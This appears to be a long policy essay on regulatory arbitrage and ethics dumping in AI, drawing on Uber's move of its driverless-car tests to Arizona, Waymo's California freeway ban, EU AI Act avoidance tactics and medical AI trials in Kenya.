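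Arbitrage also differs from breaking the law. If a company secretly does what a state forbids within that state, the state can find and punish it. Because arbitrage is lawful, or at least arguably lawful, better policing will not help. The strict state has to rewrite its rule or persuade the lenient state to tighten its own.

### What a company can move

A company can move its legal seat, or at least the office that determines who supervises it. Under the EU's data protection law, the authority in the country of a company's main European office leads most cases against it. Many American technology companies have that office in Ireland, partly because of its low taxes. Lancieri and colleagues claim that the industry has captured the Irish regulator and so prevented enforcement. This claim is too strong, because the regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, a record at the time. But it had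 not wanted to impose a fine, and did so only after the other national authorities overruled it. The EU avoided this problem for general-purpose AI models by giving enforcement to a single AI Office.

Moving a test is usually much cheaper than moving a company, because only a few people and machines have to travel. A company can also move its computing, as Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) illustrate with copyright in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with its copyright law, but it is unsettled whether that law covers training on servers outside the EU. A developer might therefore train a model abroad and sell it in the EU.

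Keeping servers outside a jurisdiction does not always put a company beyond the reach of its laws. When users sued Google under an Illinois law that protects biometric data, such as face scans, Google argued that the law did not apply because its conduct took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, focusing on the fact that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.

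Finally, a company can move a release by launching in a lenient country first and in the strict one later or never. A company that effectively blocks customers in the strict country has left that market, but one that keeps earning money from people who get around a nominal block is closer to engaging in arbitrage.

### Redesigning the product

A company may not need to move anything if it can change its product so that the rule no longer covers it. Yew and colleagues call this "avoision", a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion" that legal scholars had already applied to copyright and employment law. They count conduct as avoision if it complies with the letter of the law, defeats its purpose and saves the company money. They sort the possible tactics under the EU AI Act by how much of the law a company escapes.

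The most ambitious tactics aim to escape the Act altogether. Suppose an AI system outside Europe ranks loan applications from Europeans, and an employee there reads the ranking and makes the decisions. The company can argue that only a human decision reached the EU, not the output of an AI system. The employee's involvement may do little to protect applicants, since people tend to rely too much on a machine's advice. Lawmakers foresaw this sort of outsourcing, but the employee's role makes it harder to prove.

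Other tactics rely on exemptions. A company could describe commercial development as scientific research, or release a model as open source while withholding so much that hardly anyone else can use it. Yew and colleagues compare the first tactic to Japan's whaling, which for years killed about 330 whales annually under a research exemption in the international rules. In 2014 the International Court of Justice examined the design of Japan's Antarctic programme and ruled that the killing was not for scientific research. A court that looks at an activity's purpose rather than its label can close this route without a new law.

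The mildest tactics only move a product into a less demanding category. For example, AI systems for education can count as high-risk under the Act, but a company could reach the same schools with fewer duties by selling a general-purpose model that is good at marking essays.

Yew and colleagues present these tactics as hypotheses and acknowledge that there was little documentation of anyone using them in 2025. The motive they describe also varies with the size of the company. They cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to the cost of development. That is a lot of money for a small maker of recruitment software, but a frontier developer that spends billions of dollars would be unlikely to redesign a model to save it. It might do so to avoid delay or disclosure.

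### When moving pays

An example with invented numbers shows why the wording of a rule matters. A company that builds delivery robots wants to test a new AI driver on public pavements, either in Northland, which is strict, or in Southland, which has no rules. Northland's safety review would cost $4 million in fees and staff time and delay the launch by three months, at $2 million of lost profit a month, for a total of $10 million. Testing in Southland would cost $4 million for a second site, travel and less useful data. The company expects to earn $50 million from selling the robots in Northland.

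Northland can write its rule to require the review either for every robot a company tests on Northland's pavements or for every robot a company sells there, wherever it was tested.

| The company's choice | Cost if the rule covers tests in Northland | Cost if the rule covers sales in Northland |
|---|---|---|
| Go through the review in Northland | $10 million | $10 million |
| Test in Southland and sell in both | $4 million | $14 million |
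| Give up sales in Northland | $54 million | $50 million |

Under the rule on testing, the company saves $6 million by moving the test and still sells its robots in Northland. Under the rule on sales, moving the test wastes money because the company must pay for the review anyway. It can avoid the review only by giving up a $50 million market to save $10 million, which would be foolish.

The rule on sales works only if Northland's market is large enough. If the company expected to earn only $6 million there, it would leave, and Northland would get neither the review nor the robots. This is why small countries find it harder than the EU or California to regulate alone. A rule on sales also doesn't cover anything a company never plans to sell, such as the experimental model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

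Southland could stop the arbitrage without copying Northland. If it introduced its own $7 million review, testing there would cost $11 million in all and the company would stay in Northland. Northland could also act alone by making its review faster, without dropping any safety requirements. If the review caused no delay, it would cost $4 million, the same as moving, and the company would have no reason to leave.

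These figures exclude harm to pedestrians. Suppose a test causes $8 million of harm on average without a review and $1 million with one. A company that never pays for the harm will ignore it and go to Southland. If Southland's courts made the company pay in full, testing there would cost it $12 million, compared with $11 million in Northland. A strong liability law can therefore discourage arbitrage even in a state that doesn't review tests beforehand.

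Northland could also apply its rule to every company headquartered there, wherever it tests. A company could then avoid the rule only by moving its headquarters, which would cost far more than moving a few robots. States have the authority to do this, but few AI laws use that authority to regulate testing.

### Uber's move to Arizona

The best-documented case of arbitrage in AI testing began in San Francisco, Uber's home city. On 14 December 2016 Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets there without the permit California required for testing autonomous vehicles. The permit cost $150, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Halts San Francisco Driverless Cars As DMV Revokes Test Fleet Registration*. The Drive's *California DMV Revokes Registrations for Autonomous Uber Fleet* reported that twenty other manufacturers were already testing with permits and that Uber could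 have obtained one within 72 hours.

California's rules applied to vehicles that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring" of a human, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California*. Uber argued that its cars were not autonomous under this definition because a person sat at the wheel of each one and had to watch the road. This resembles avoision, except that Uber had not redesigned its cars. The argument would have exempted practically every company that tested with a safety driver, including most of those that had taken out permits.

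The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rejected the argument and on 21 December revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber had already warned that it was prepared to go somewhere with friendlier regulations, according to KQED's *Uber to State*. The next morning the cars left for Arizona by truck, a company spokesperson said (Kokalitcheva 2016, *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*).

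Arizona had been competing for this business. Its governor, Doug Ducey, called California's rules "over-regulation" and announced, "California may not want you, but we do" (Associated Press, *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*, 2016). The same day, the state's transport department advertised that Arizona required "no special permits or licensing" (Arizona Department of Transportation, *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona*, 2016). In 2015, Ducey had signed an order that allowed testing as long as someone inside or outside the car could direct it if necessary.

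Uber is unlikely to have moved its cars to save the $150 permit fee. It publicly argued about the definition of an autonomous vehicle, but a Californian permit also required a company to train its operators, report crashes and tell the state every year how often the software or the operator had switched the system off. Uber may have cared more about these requirements than about the fee. It took out a Californian permit in March 2017 and continued to test in Arizona.

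The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents but cannot make rules, described what happened next in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At first two employees rode in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. In autumn 2017 Uber cut this to one, which let it put more cars on the road. No Arizona rule required the company to explain the change.

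On the night of 18 March 2018, the operator of one of Uber's cars was alone in it, streaming a television show on her phone. The software detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, and never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when it could no longer avoid a crash, leaving that to the operator. The operator looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to prevent the crash.

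The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also cited Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight" of testing. Uber stopped its tests on all public roads the day after the crash, and Ducey suspended its permission to test in Arizona a week later, on 26 March.

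It is less certain that California's rules would have saved Herzberg. They required operators to be trained and to monitor the car, but did not require a second person in it. Uber already banned phones and had cameras pointed at its operators, but it rarely looked at the footage, so the weakness was in supervision. An examiner who asked how Uber checked that its operators were watching the road might have found this. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require applications that include a plan for inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate them before any test. It also conceded that no comprehensive study had measured whether state regulations make testing safer.

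Uber moved its test because of a rule, the new state asked it for no information, and the investigators found that the lack of oversight contributed to a death. The case supports only a limited conclusion, because nobody can show that the same car with the same operator would have been safe in San Francisco.

### Driverless-car rules since the crash

Arizona had not changed its requirements by the time the NTSB reported in November 2019, so any other company could still test there as Uber had. Uber restarted testing in Pennsylvania, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh offices, at no more than 25 miles an hour and with two people in the car. By then, Pennsylvania had published testing guidance, partly in response to the crash. Its permit was voluntary, but all six developers in the state applied because they valued it as a stamp of approval. The state asked each of them for more information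 before approving their applications.

A company can thus have reasons to seek out a reviewer. California's experience also suggests this. In January 2019, 62 developers held testing permits there, although they could have gone to one of the 21 states with no rules on testing.

| State | Rules in 2019 | Changes since then |
|---|---|---|
| California | A permit for every test, after the DMV has reviewed an application | More demanding rules in April 2026, which also open the state to heavy trucks |
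| Pennsylvania | An optional permit, with a person always in the car | A 2022 law allows empty cars and makes state certification compulsory |
| Arizona | No extra duties with a person in the car, and a written statement for an empty one | A 2021 law keeps the reliance on companies' own statements |
| Texas | No permit | A 2025 law requires state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles |

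California now has the most elaborate system of the four. A company tests first with a safety driver, then without one, and may then apply to carry the public. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, an ordinary car must cover 50,000 miles of driverless testing on public roads before that last step. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, and the California DMV can show it to outside experts. The department can now also limit where, when and how fast a fleet drives instead of fully suspending it, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

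The department used such a power in November 2026 against Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any Californian freeway, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. California acted six days after the first incident, although nobody had been hurt. Arizona took eight days to suspend Uber after a death.

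Waymo then also stopped its driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although the California DMV has no authority outside the state. It continued to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Uber had done roughly the opposite, moving its cars to a place where California's decision did not apply.

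There are several likely reasons. The same software drives Waymo's cars in every city, so a fault in California also affects its cars in Phoenix. The company had recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June over the same problem, and a serious crash in Arizona after a Californian warning would have been hard to defend in court. Waymo also has a lot to lose in California, where it runs more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A company at the testing stage, as Uber was in 2016, has little to lose by leaving.

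Lenient states can also bring benefits. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, before it did so in any Californian city, and California could learn from what happened there. Waymo now claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that is right, the years of testing in Arizona have prevented injuries elsewhere, and a rule that delayed the testing would have done harm too. But the people of Tempe bore the risk of that testing without being asked.

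Driverless trucks are a more recent example. Until April 2026 California did not allow driverless vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds, and ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reported that the truck developer Aurora, which had bought Uber's self-driving unit in 2020, had been testing in Texas since 2025. Texas also has long, busy freight routes, so the rules were probably not the only reason for testing there. A draft of California's truck rules would have required 500,000 test miles at each stage and let companies do up to 400,000 of them in other states (FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*). California would have accepted experience gained under laxer rules, but still required at least 100,000 miles per stage under its own supervision.

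### Race to the bottom or export of strict rules

One theory predicts that when such differences persist, they lead to a race to the bottom. A lenient state attracts companies, and stricter states loosen their own rules for fear of losing jobs and tax revenue, until no state has strong rules. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, applied this idea to AI in *The AI Governance Arbitrage* in March 2026. He compared developers to merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax, and warned that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage. His argument is about incentives, and he named no developer that had moved.

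States that test driverless cars have not so far followed one another in loosening their rules. California kept its permits after Arizona welcomed the cars, and Pennsylvania and Texas have since added requirements. This is probably in part because someone died on a public road and because voters can see the cars.

The rival theory is that strict rules spread. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect. If a market is too big to leave, and making one version of a product is cheaper than making several, companies will adopt the strictest rule everywhere. Lancieri and colleagues cite Apple, which changed its chargers worldwide after the EU required a common type. Waymo's pause on freeways in other states followed a similar logic, although no law required it.

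Whether an AI rule spreads beyond the place that made it depends mainly on whether companies can cheaply make different versions for different places. They often can for a chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI, for example, was able to close ChatGPT in Italy alone. Safety testing is harder to separate by country, because a developer that has tested a model's hacking skills for European regulators has also tested the model it sells in Brazil. Duties to test a model and protect it from theft are therefore more likely to spread than rules about what it may say to users. This holds only while the developer sells the same model in both places, so the duty to test does not spread if the developer withholds the model from Europe.

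In the academic article *AI regulation*, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) expect neither theory to prevail in the near future. They describe four possible worlds, in which countries keep their own rules and tolerate some arbitrage, agree on common rules, follow one dominant regulator, or insist on separate products for each market. They predict "strategic fragmentation", in which governments act independently on matters such as computing and training data and cooperate where it benefits them. They present the choice as a trade-off, because letting national rules differ invites arbitrage, but forcing every company to obey each country's rules in full can split the market.

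They worry most that rules will converge because companies have persuaded every government to require little. In 2025 they suggested that President Trump's early orders on AI might encourage companies to move operations to the United States for its lighter rules. The export order against Anthropic in June 2026 complicates this, since a developer that chooses a jurisdiction for its lack of statutes may still face government action there.

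### What frontier developers have done

AI companies have often warned that strict rules will drive them away. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that arbitrage would push AI development towards places with minimal oversight. A month later, in a copyright consultation, OpenAI told the British government that companies choose where to train models based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". It was lobbying both governments for looser rules. OpenAI has since opened more European offices and signed the EU's Code of Practice.

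Surveys are not much better as evidence. Abiri cites one by Tech Nation, a British technology industry group, in which 43% of founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters out of the UK. Founders can consider a move without committing to it, and Britain had no AI statute for them to avoid by leaving. Tech Nation itself pointed to shortages of skilled staff and of capital for growing companies.

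But a company's threat to leave can work even if no company leaves. The British government delayed its AI bill in 2024, and Abiri attributes the delay partly to policymakers' fear that overly prescriptive rules would scare off investment. A company that gets the rule it wants has no reason to move, so counting departures will understate how much the possibility of leaving pressures governments.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that governments should stop giving in to pressure to weaken their rules. He calls the belief that a country must drop safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and thinks it rests on three mistaken assumptions. The first is that a lead will last. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that gives up its safeguards gains months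 at most. The second is that rules slow development a lot. The third is that dropping the rules makes a country safer, even though rivals soon have the same dangerous capabilities and no country has the safeguards.

The second assumption matters most for arbitrage, because companies have little reason to move if rules cost them little. Abiri's best example is the US Food and Drug Administration. After Congress let the agency charge companies fees and gave it deadlines, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9, and approvals rose. Northland's faster review is the same remedy. Abiri also cites Bradford's finding that Europe lags in technology mainly because of shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour law.

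Some of Abiri's other evidence is weaker. Companies that completed a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but stronger companies may have been more likely to enter the scheme and finish it. Abiri acknowledges that badly designed rules do harm, and cites the American banking reforms after the 2008 crisis, which he says cost banks more than $50 billion a year. He also mostly asks whether regulation slows whole industries, not whether a company will move a single inconvenient test, as Uber did overnight.

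Withheld products are the clearest sign that companies respond to European rules. Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. This was a partial withdrawal rather than arbitrage, because the companies gave up European sales for a time. The main obstacles were EU rules other than the AI Act. Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms when it held back its AI features in 2024, and it released them there the following spring. Meta's complaint in 2024 concerned data protection.

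Data centres are the expensive part of AI that companies could move, but so far companies seem to choose their locations more for electricity and money than for AI law. OpenAI chose Abilene, Texas, which offered land and power, for the first site of its Stargate project, and joined an Emirati company to build another in Abu Dhabi, which offered energy and state-backed capital. Moving servers would also do little to avoid regulation, since neither California's frontier AI law nor the EU's depends mainly on where the computers are. Companies would have a stronger reason to build elsewhere if a country reviewed the training of models, but none of the leading jurisdictions does this.

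No frontier developer is known to have moved abroad to escape regulation, but this is weak evidence about what developers would do under stricter rules. In 2026 a developer in San Francisco or London needed nobody's permission for a hacking test, so it had nothing to gain by going abroad. The companies whose agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer were not trying to avoid a regulator. If California or Britain began to require approval before such a test, how easily developers could move would matter, and moving software could be very easy. Engineers could stay at their desks and rent servers in another country within minutes.

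Such a move would also be hard to detect. Reporters could photograph Uber's cars on a truck, but developers do not routinely publish where they run their dangerous tests, and the public has no record of whether a company has ever chosen a location because of the rules there. New York's register of developers will not fill this gap because it will not record their tests. A regulator could require each developer to record where it ran a hazardous test and why it chose that place. The regulator would have to start collecting these records before it introduced a strict rule, so that it could compare companies' behaviour before and after.

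## Testing on people where ethical review is weak

When Uber moved its test cars to Arizona, the people of Tempe took on a risk that California's rules might have reduced. Medical researchers call a similar pattern in their field ethics dumping, which means doing research abroad that ethical review at home would not allow. An ethics committee, a panel that examines a study on people before it starts, normally does this review.

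### Where the idea comes from

The European Commission coined the term "ethics dumping" around 2013, out of concern that European organisations were doing research elsewhere in ways Europe would not accept. In *Ethics Dumping*, Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues (2021) analysed 28 cases that met three criteria. A partner from a high-income country worked on a project in a poorer one. The project included something the richer country would have prohibited, severely restricted or considered unethical. And it harmed or exploited participants, local researchers, communities, animals or the environment.

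In 1995, a team from an American university collected blood from tens of thousands of poor villagers in the Chinese province of Anhui and exported the samples for research on asthma, diabetes and hypertension. Each donor received a free meal and up to $3 for expenses and lost work. A drug company that had helped pay for the project obtained the genetic information, claimed the patents and attracted millions of dollars of investment.

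Ethics dumping overlaps with regulatory arbitrage, but a researcher who has never compared two countries' rules can still commit it through ignorance or carelessness. In ethics dumping, research subjects bear the harm to their health, privacy or data, and they usually have little say in the study's design or in who profits from it. By contrast, a developer that trains a model on servers in a country with lax copyright law may deprive authors of income, but it does not experiment on anyone.

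In *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence*, Bélisle-Pipon and Victor use "ethics dumping" in a different sense. They argue that developers build their own values into AI systems and leave users to deal with the consequences. OpenAI, for example, developed a way to watermark ChatGPT's text but held it back after almost 30% of surveyed users said they would use ChatGPT less if it were watermarked. Other people then had to work out whether a person or ChatGPT had written a text. The complaint may be fair, but it applies as much to a school in Boston as to one in Nairobi, and research law cannot solve the problem because the people affected are not research subjects.

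### Do European rules push data collection abroad?

*Accounting for EU external effects* (van Kolfschooten, Parwani and Perehudoff, 2026) argues that AI developers may be repeating the history of offshore drug trials with health data. Developers of medical AI need large numbers of patient records. These are hard to get in the EU because hospitals store them in incompatible formats, they are expensive, and the GDPR allows the processing of health data only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. The AI Act adds requirements for the quality of training data. Developers therefore look for records in poorer countries, especially in sub-Saharan Africa, and EU law does not stop them from selling the resulting product in Europe.

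Only some of those obstacles are legal. Incompatible records and high prices would send developers abroad even if the EU had no data protection law.

The assumption that African countries offer weaker protection is broadly right. *Rethinking Norm-Setting in Africa's Digital Present* (Junck, 2026) reports that 30 of the 40 African countries assessed for a 2024 index lacked robust safeguards for AI. But laws that aren't specific to AI also offer protection, such as the data protection act Kenya has had since 2019.

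The GDPR covers data processing connected with a company's EU establishment, wherever the people concerned live. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues' claim that EU-based developers can train models on the data of people outside the EU without being bound by the regulation is therefore too broad. The EU's data protection authorities say, for example, that a French company must comply even if its car-sharing app serves only Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. A Berlin start-up that collects chest X-rays in Ghana must also comply, although a Ghanaian patient would struggle to enforce the law against it. A developer with no European establishment, however, could collect the same X-rays under Ghanaian law alone and sell the product in Europe. The AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to document how they obtained their data, but not to show that patients abroad agreed.

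African data is also an imperfect substitute for European data. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues cite a finding that a breast cancer detection tool worked less well in sub-Saharan Africa than in rich countries. Tools trained on African data should likewise work less well in Europe, and the AI Act requires a high-risk system's training data to suit the place where it will be used.

There is little evidence of actual relocation. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues describe three activities by technology companies in Africa, but concede that two of them, building internet infrastructure and exporting AI products, do not follow directly from EU rules. One of their examples, Facebook's free package of websites for more than twenty African countries, launched in 2016, two years before the GDPR applied. For the third activity, large-scale collection of personal data, they cite research showing that it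 happens, but no case in which a developer collected health data in Africa because of a European rule. They acknowledge that the full extent of this collection is hard to trace because developers keep their data agreements secret.

In the drug industry, the location of trials corresponds more closely to differences in regulation. AstraZeneca ran placebo trials of its antipsychotic Seroquel on people with schizophrenia or acute mania, almost exclusively in countries such as India, Malaysia and South Africa. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues attribute the choice of countries to strict laws in the EU and the US.

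Collecting patients' data without consent is wrong whatever drove the company there, but the right remedy depends on the cause. Relaxing EU law might help if it were the main cause, but if the main causes are poverty and weak enforcement, relaxing it would only leave Europeans less protected. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues propose a remedy that works in either case, which is for the EU to allow an AI system on its market only if the developer collected the data ethically, wherever that happened. They admit that other countries may resent this as Europe imposing its own norms.

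### Which rules follow a trial abroad

The proposal borrows from medicines law, which already sets conditions on trials in other countries. Other duties depend on who funds the study.

The US "Common Rule" (45 CFR part 46) covers research on people that a participating federal agency conducts or funds in any country. An American university with a federal grant for a study in Uganda needs approval from an ethics committee and, in most cases, the informed consent of the participants. The agency may accept local procedures instead if they protect people at least as well. The rule does not apply to a company that spends its own money, whether it tests in Uganda or the United States. The company may still have duties to the FDA, which accepts foreign trial data to support a medical device only if the trial followed good clinical practice, including ethical review.

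Under Article 25 of EU Regulation 536/2014, when a sponsor applies to run a drug trial, the authorities must disregard data from an earlier trial elsewhere unless that trial followed principles equivalent to the EU's on the rights and safety of participants and the reliability of the data. Regulation 726/2004 sets a similar ethical condition for applications to sell a medicine. Like Northland's rule on sales, these rules apply wherever a company runs its trial if it wants to use the results in Europe. They can protect many people, since applications between 2005 and 2011 included the results of 23,165 patients at 1,024 sites in Africa. But they do not cover a program that reads X-rays, because it is not a medicine. EU law on medical devices does require clinical investigations to follow ethical principles, but many AI devices need no such investigation, and the requirement does not extend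 to data that a company gathers through a health app.

The Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association first adopted in 1964, sets out principles for all medical research on people. Its 2024 revision calls for ethics committees in both the sponsoring and the host country to approve international studies. The Declaration is not itself legally binding, but many national laws and medical journals rely on it.

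The TRUST Code, named after the EU-funded project that wrote it, addresses ethics dumping. Its 23 short articles rule out research in poorer settings that would be prohibited in richer ones, with possible exceptions for local conditions such as diseases that rich countries do not have. The European Commission made the code mandatory for research it funds in 2018, and by September 2020 it applied in more than 40 countries. It covers only researchers whose funder has adopted it.

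| Rule | What brings a trial under it | Does it reach a privately funded AI trial? |
|---|---|---|
| US Common Rule | Federal money | No |
| FDA rules on foreign data | An application to the FDA | Only if the product is a medical device and the company submits the data |
| Regulation 536/2014, Article 25 | An application to run a drug trial in the EU | Only if the AI was part of a drug trial |
| Declaration of Helsinki | Medical research on people | Yes, but only as an ethical standard |
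| TRUST Code | A grant from a funder that has adopted it | No |
| Law of the host country | Research on its territory | Yes, if its law covers the trial |

A company testing AI with its own money may face no binding rule except the host country's. Protecting participants then depends heavily on local ethics committees, which foreign researchers do not always respect. Schroeder and colleagues report that chairs of Kenyan committees have described researchers who refused to provide a full breakdown of costs, or who said local approval was unnecessary because a committee at home had already approved the study. WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) warns that private companies might not submit such research for ethics review at all.

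A company can also test AI on people without calling it research. In 2021 and 2022 Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that Sam Altman co-founded, scanned the eyes of about half a million people in a "field test" across 24 countries, more than half of them developing. It used the scans to train its recognition software. Many recruits received cash, gifts or the promise of digital coins. Because this was a product test, it fell outside the usual system of research ethics committees. Around 350,000 Kenyans had signed up by August 2023, when Kenya suspended the project. Almost two years later, in May 2025, the country's High Court ordered the company to delete their biometric data under Kenya's data protection law, because it had not properly assessed the risks beforehand and had used payment to induce consent.

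### Screening trials in India and an AI tool in Nairobi

Two sets of trials show how much depends on what researchers withhold from the comparison group. In the older set, which did not involve AI, researchers ran three trials of cervical cancer screening in India from the late 1990s, with money from the US National Cancer Institute and the Gates Foundation. The trial in Osmanabad district assigned about 131,700 women, by groups of villages, to a test for the virus that causes the cancer, a smear test, a visual examination or usual care, which meant no screening. Over eight years, 34 women died of cervical cancer in the group offered the virus test, and 64 died in the slightly smaller unscreened group.

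Across the three trials, nearly 139,000 women went unscreened and at least 254 of them died of the disease. Rich countries had used smear tests for decades, so a committee there would have been unlikely to approve an unscreened group. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues also say that the trials were not subject to legal oversight. However, the Common Rule did apply to the Mumbai trial because it had US federal funding, and the US government's office for research protections found that the women there had not received enough information to give informed consent. But the office investigated only after an American doctor complained, more than a decade after the trial began. The researchers argued in their defence that India had no national screening programme, so the unscreened women received the care they would have had anyway, and that the trials showed which cheap methods save lives.

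*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 study at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The study tested AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to read a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green light if all is well, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious danger. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinical officers, who have three years of training and do most of the work of family doctors in Kenya. The study covered almost 40,000 visits. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Patients did not clearly fare better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference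 that could be due to chance.

The ethics committee of Amref Health Africa, a health charity, approved the study, as did Kenya's health ministry, its digital health agency and Nairobi County. The national science commission issued a research licence. The committee did not require separate consent because the tool was part of Penda's own rollout and the researchers used only routine records without names. The researchers left out more than 11,000 eligible visits by patients who had not agreed to Penda's general consent form, which allows research on such records. But the form concerned the use of data, so a patient who refused it could presumably still see a clinician who was using the AI.

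The study had other weaknesses. OpenAI paid for it, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the visits. Korom and colleagues list only Kenyan approvals, whereas the Declaration of Helsinki now calls for approval by an ethics committee in the sponsor's country as well.

A second trial of nearly the same tool had stricter safeguards. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI provided computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. Patients gave written consent after hearing that AI would assist their clinician. An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

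Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this result was also compatible with no effect. One of the researchers says in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Six patients died during the trial, and independent reviewers did not attribute any of the deaths to the tool. Kenyan doctors examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the product was outside its remit, so the ethical review covered the research but not the product.

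Like the Indian trials, the first Nairobi study withheld something from its comparison group, in this case the AI's alerts. The AI ran silently during those visits, and in one of them it raised several red alerts about a young adult with chest pain. The clinician could not see them, and the patient died. Korom and colleagues think showing the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care. An infant in the group with AI also died early in the study, when red alerts did not appear reliably on clinicians' screens.

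The difference is what the researchers knew beforehand. Decades of evidence supported smear tests, but in January 2025 nobody knew whether AI alerts would help patients in a Nairobi clinic, and the larger question is still open after two studies. Withholding an unproven tool from some patients is the ordinary way to test whether it works.

The Nairobi studies do not meet Schroeder and colleagues' criteria for ethics dumping either. American hospitals often introduce similar software as "quality improvement", which generally needs no approval from an ethics committee, and the Common Rule would not have covered a study that OpenAI paid for in the United States. Neither study found that the tool's advice had harmed a patient. Criticism of the first study's weaker consent procedure is fair, but it would be equally fair if the study had been done in Boston.

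### What poorer countries lose when trials stay away

Keeping trials out of poorer countries also harms people there. According to researchers quoted by Semafor, Africa has about 20% of the world's population and 25% of its disease, but drug trials largely exclude it. Diet, genetics and environment can change how a drug works, so African doctors prescribe medicines that nobody has tested on people like their patients. AI tools raise the same problem because developers train most of them on records from rich countries.

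Local studies can lead to large benefits. A study in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, used AI to screen the chest X-rays of nearly 10,000 people for tuberculosis. By the end of 2024, a national programme using the same kind of screening had covered more than 450,000 people through 33 mobile clinics, according to allAfrica's *Smarter Healthcare, Unequal Outcomes?* (2026). ICTworks' *Compute Reality of Artificial Intelligence in Global Health LMICs* goes further, arguing that it would be negligent to refuse to let AI read X-rays in Malawi, which has about one radiologist for every 8.8 million people.

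These are good reasons to run trials in Africa, but not to run them with weak review. The second Nairobi trial went ahead with proper consent, and only 322 of the 10,913 eligible patients, about 3%, declined to take part.

A trial can also produce evidence with little lasting benefit to the people who took part, as in Anhui. In The Star (2026), a Kenyan newspaper, a surgeon argued that Africans should help design foreign AI projects from the first week, own the data and lead the work. The surgeon wants Kenya to write these conditions into its AI bill and ethics reviews, and to refuse projects that don't meet them. Some would be hard to meet. ICTworks points out that even a perfect AI radiology tool would be useless to Malawi at present, because the country lacks the computing capacity to run it.

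A European committee that blocked a Kenyan trial which Kenyan reviewers wanted could also be wrongly assuming that it knows what Kenya needs. Schroeder and colleagues criticise researchers who make this assumption about poorer countries, such as the American team that developed a banana rich in vitamin A for Uganda, where some ordinary bananas already contained more of the nutrient. Requiring approval from both countries avoids some of these mistakes if the foreign committee checks its own researchers' conduct and leaves the local committee to judge local need.

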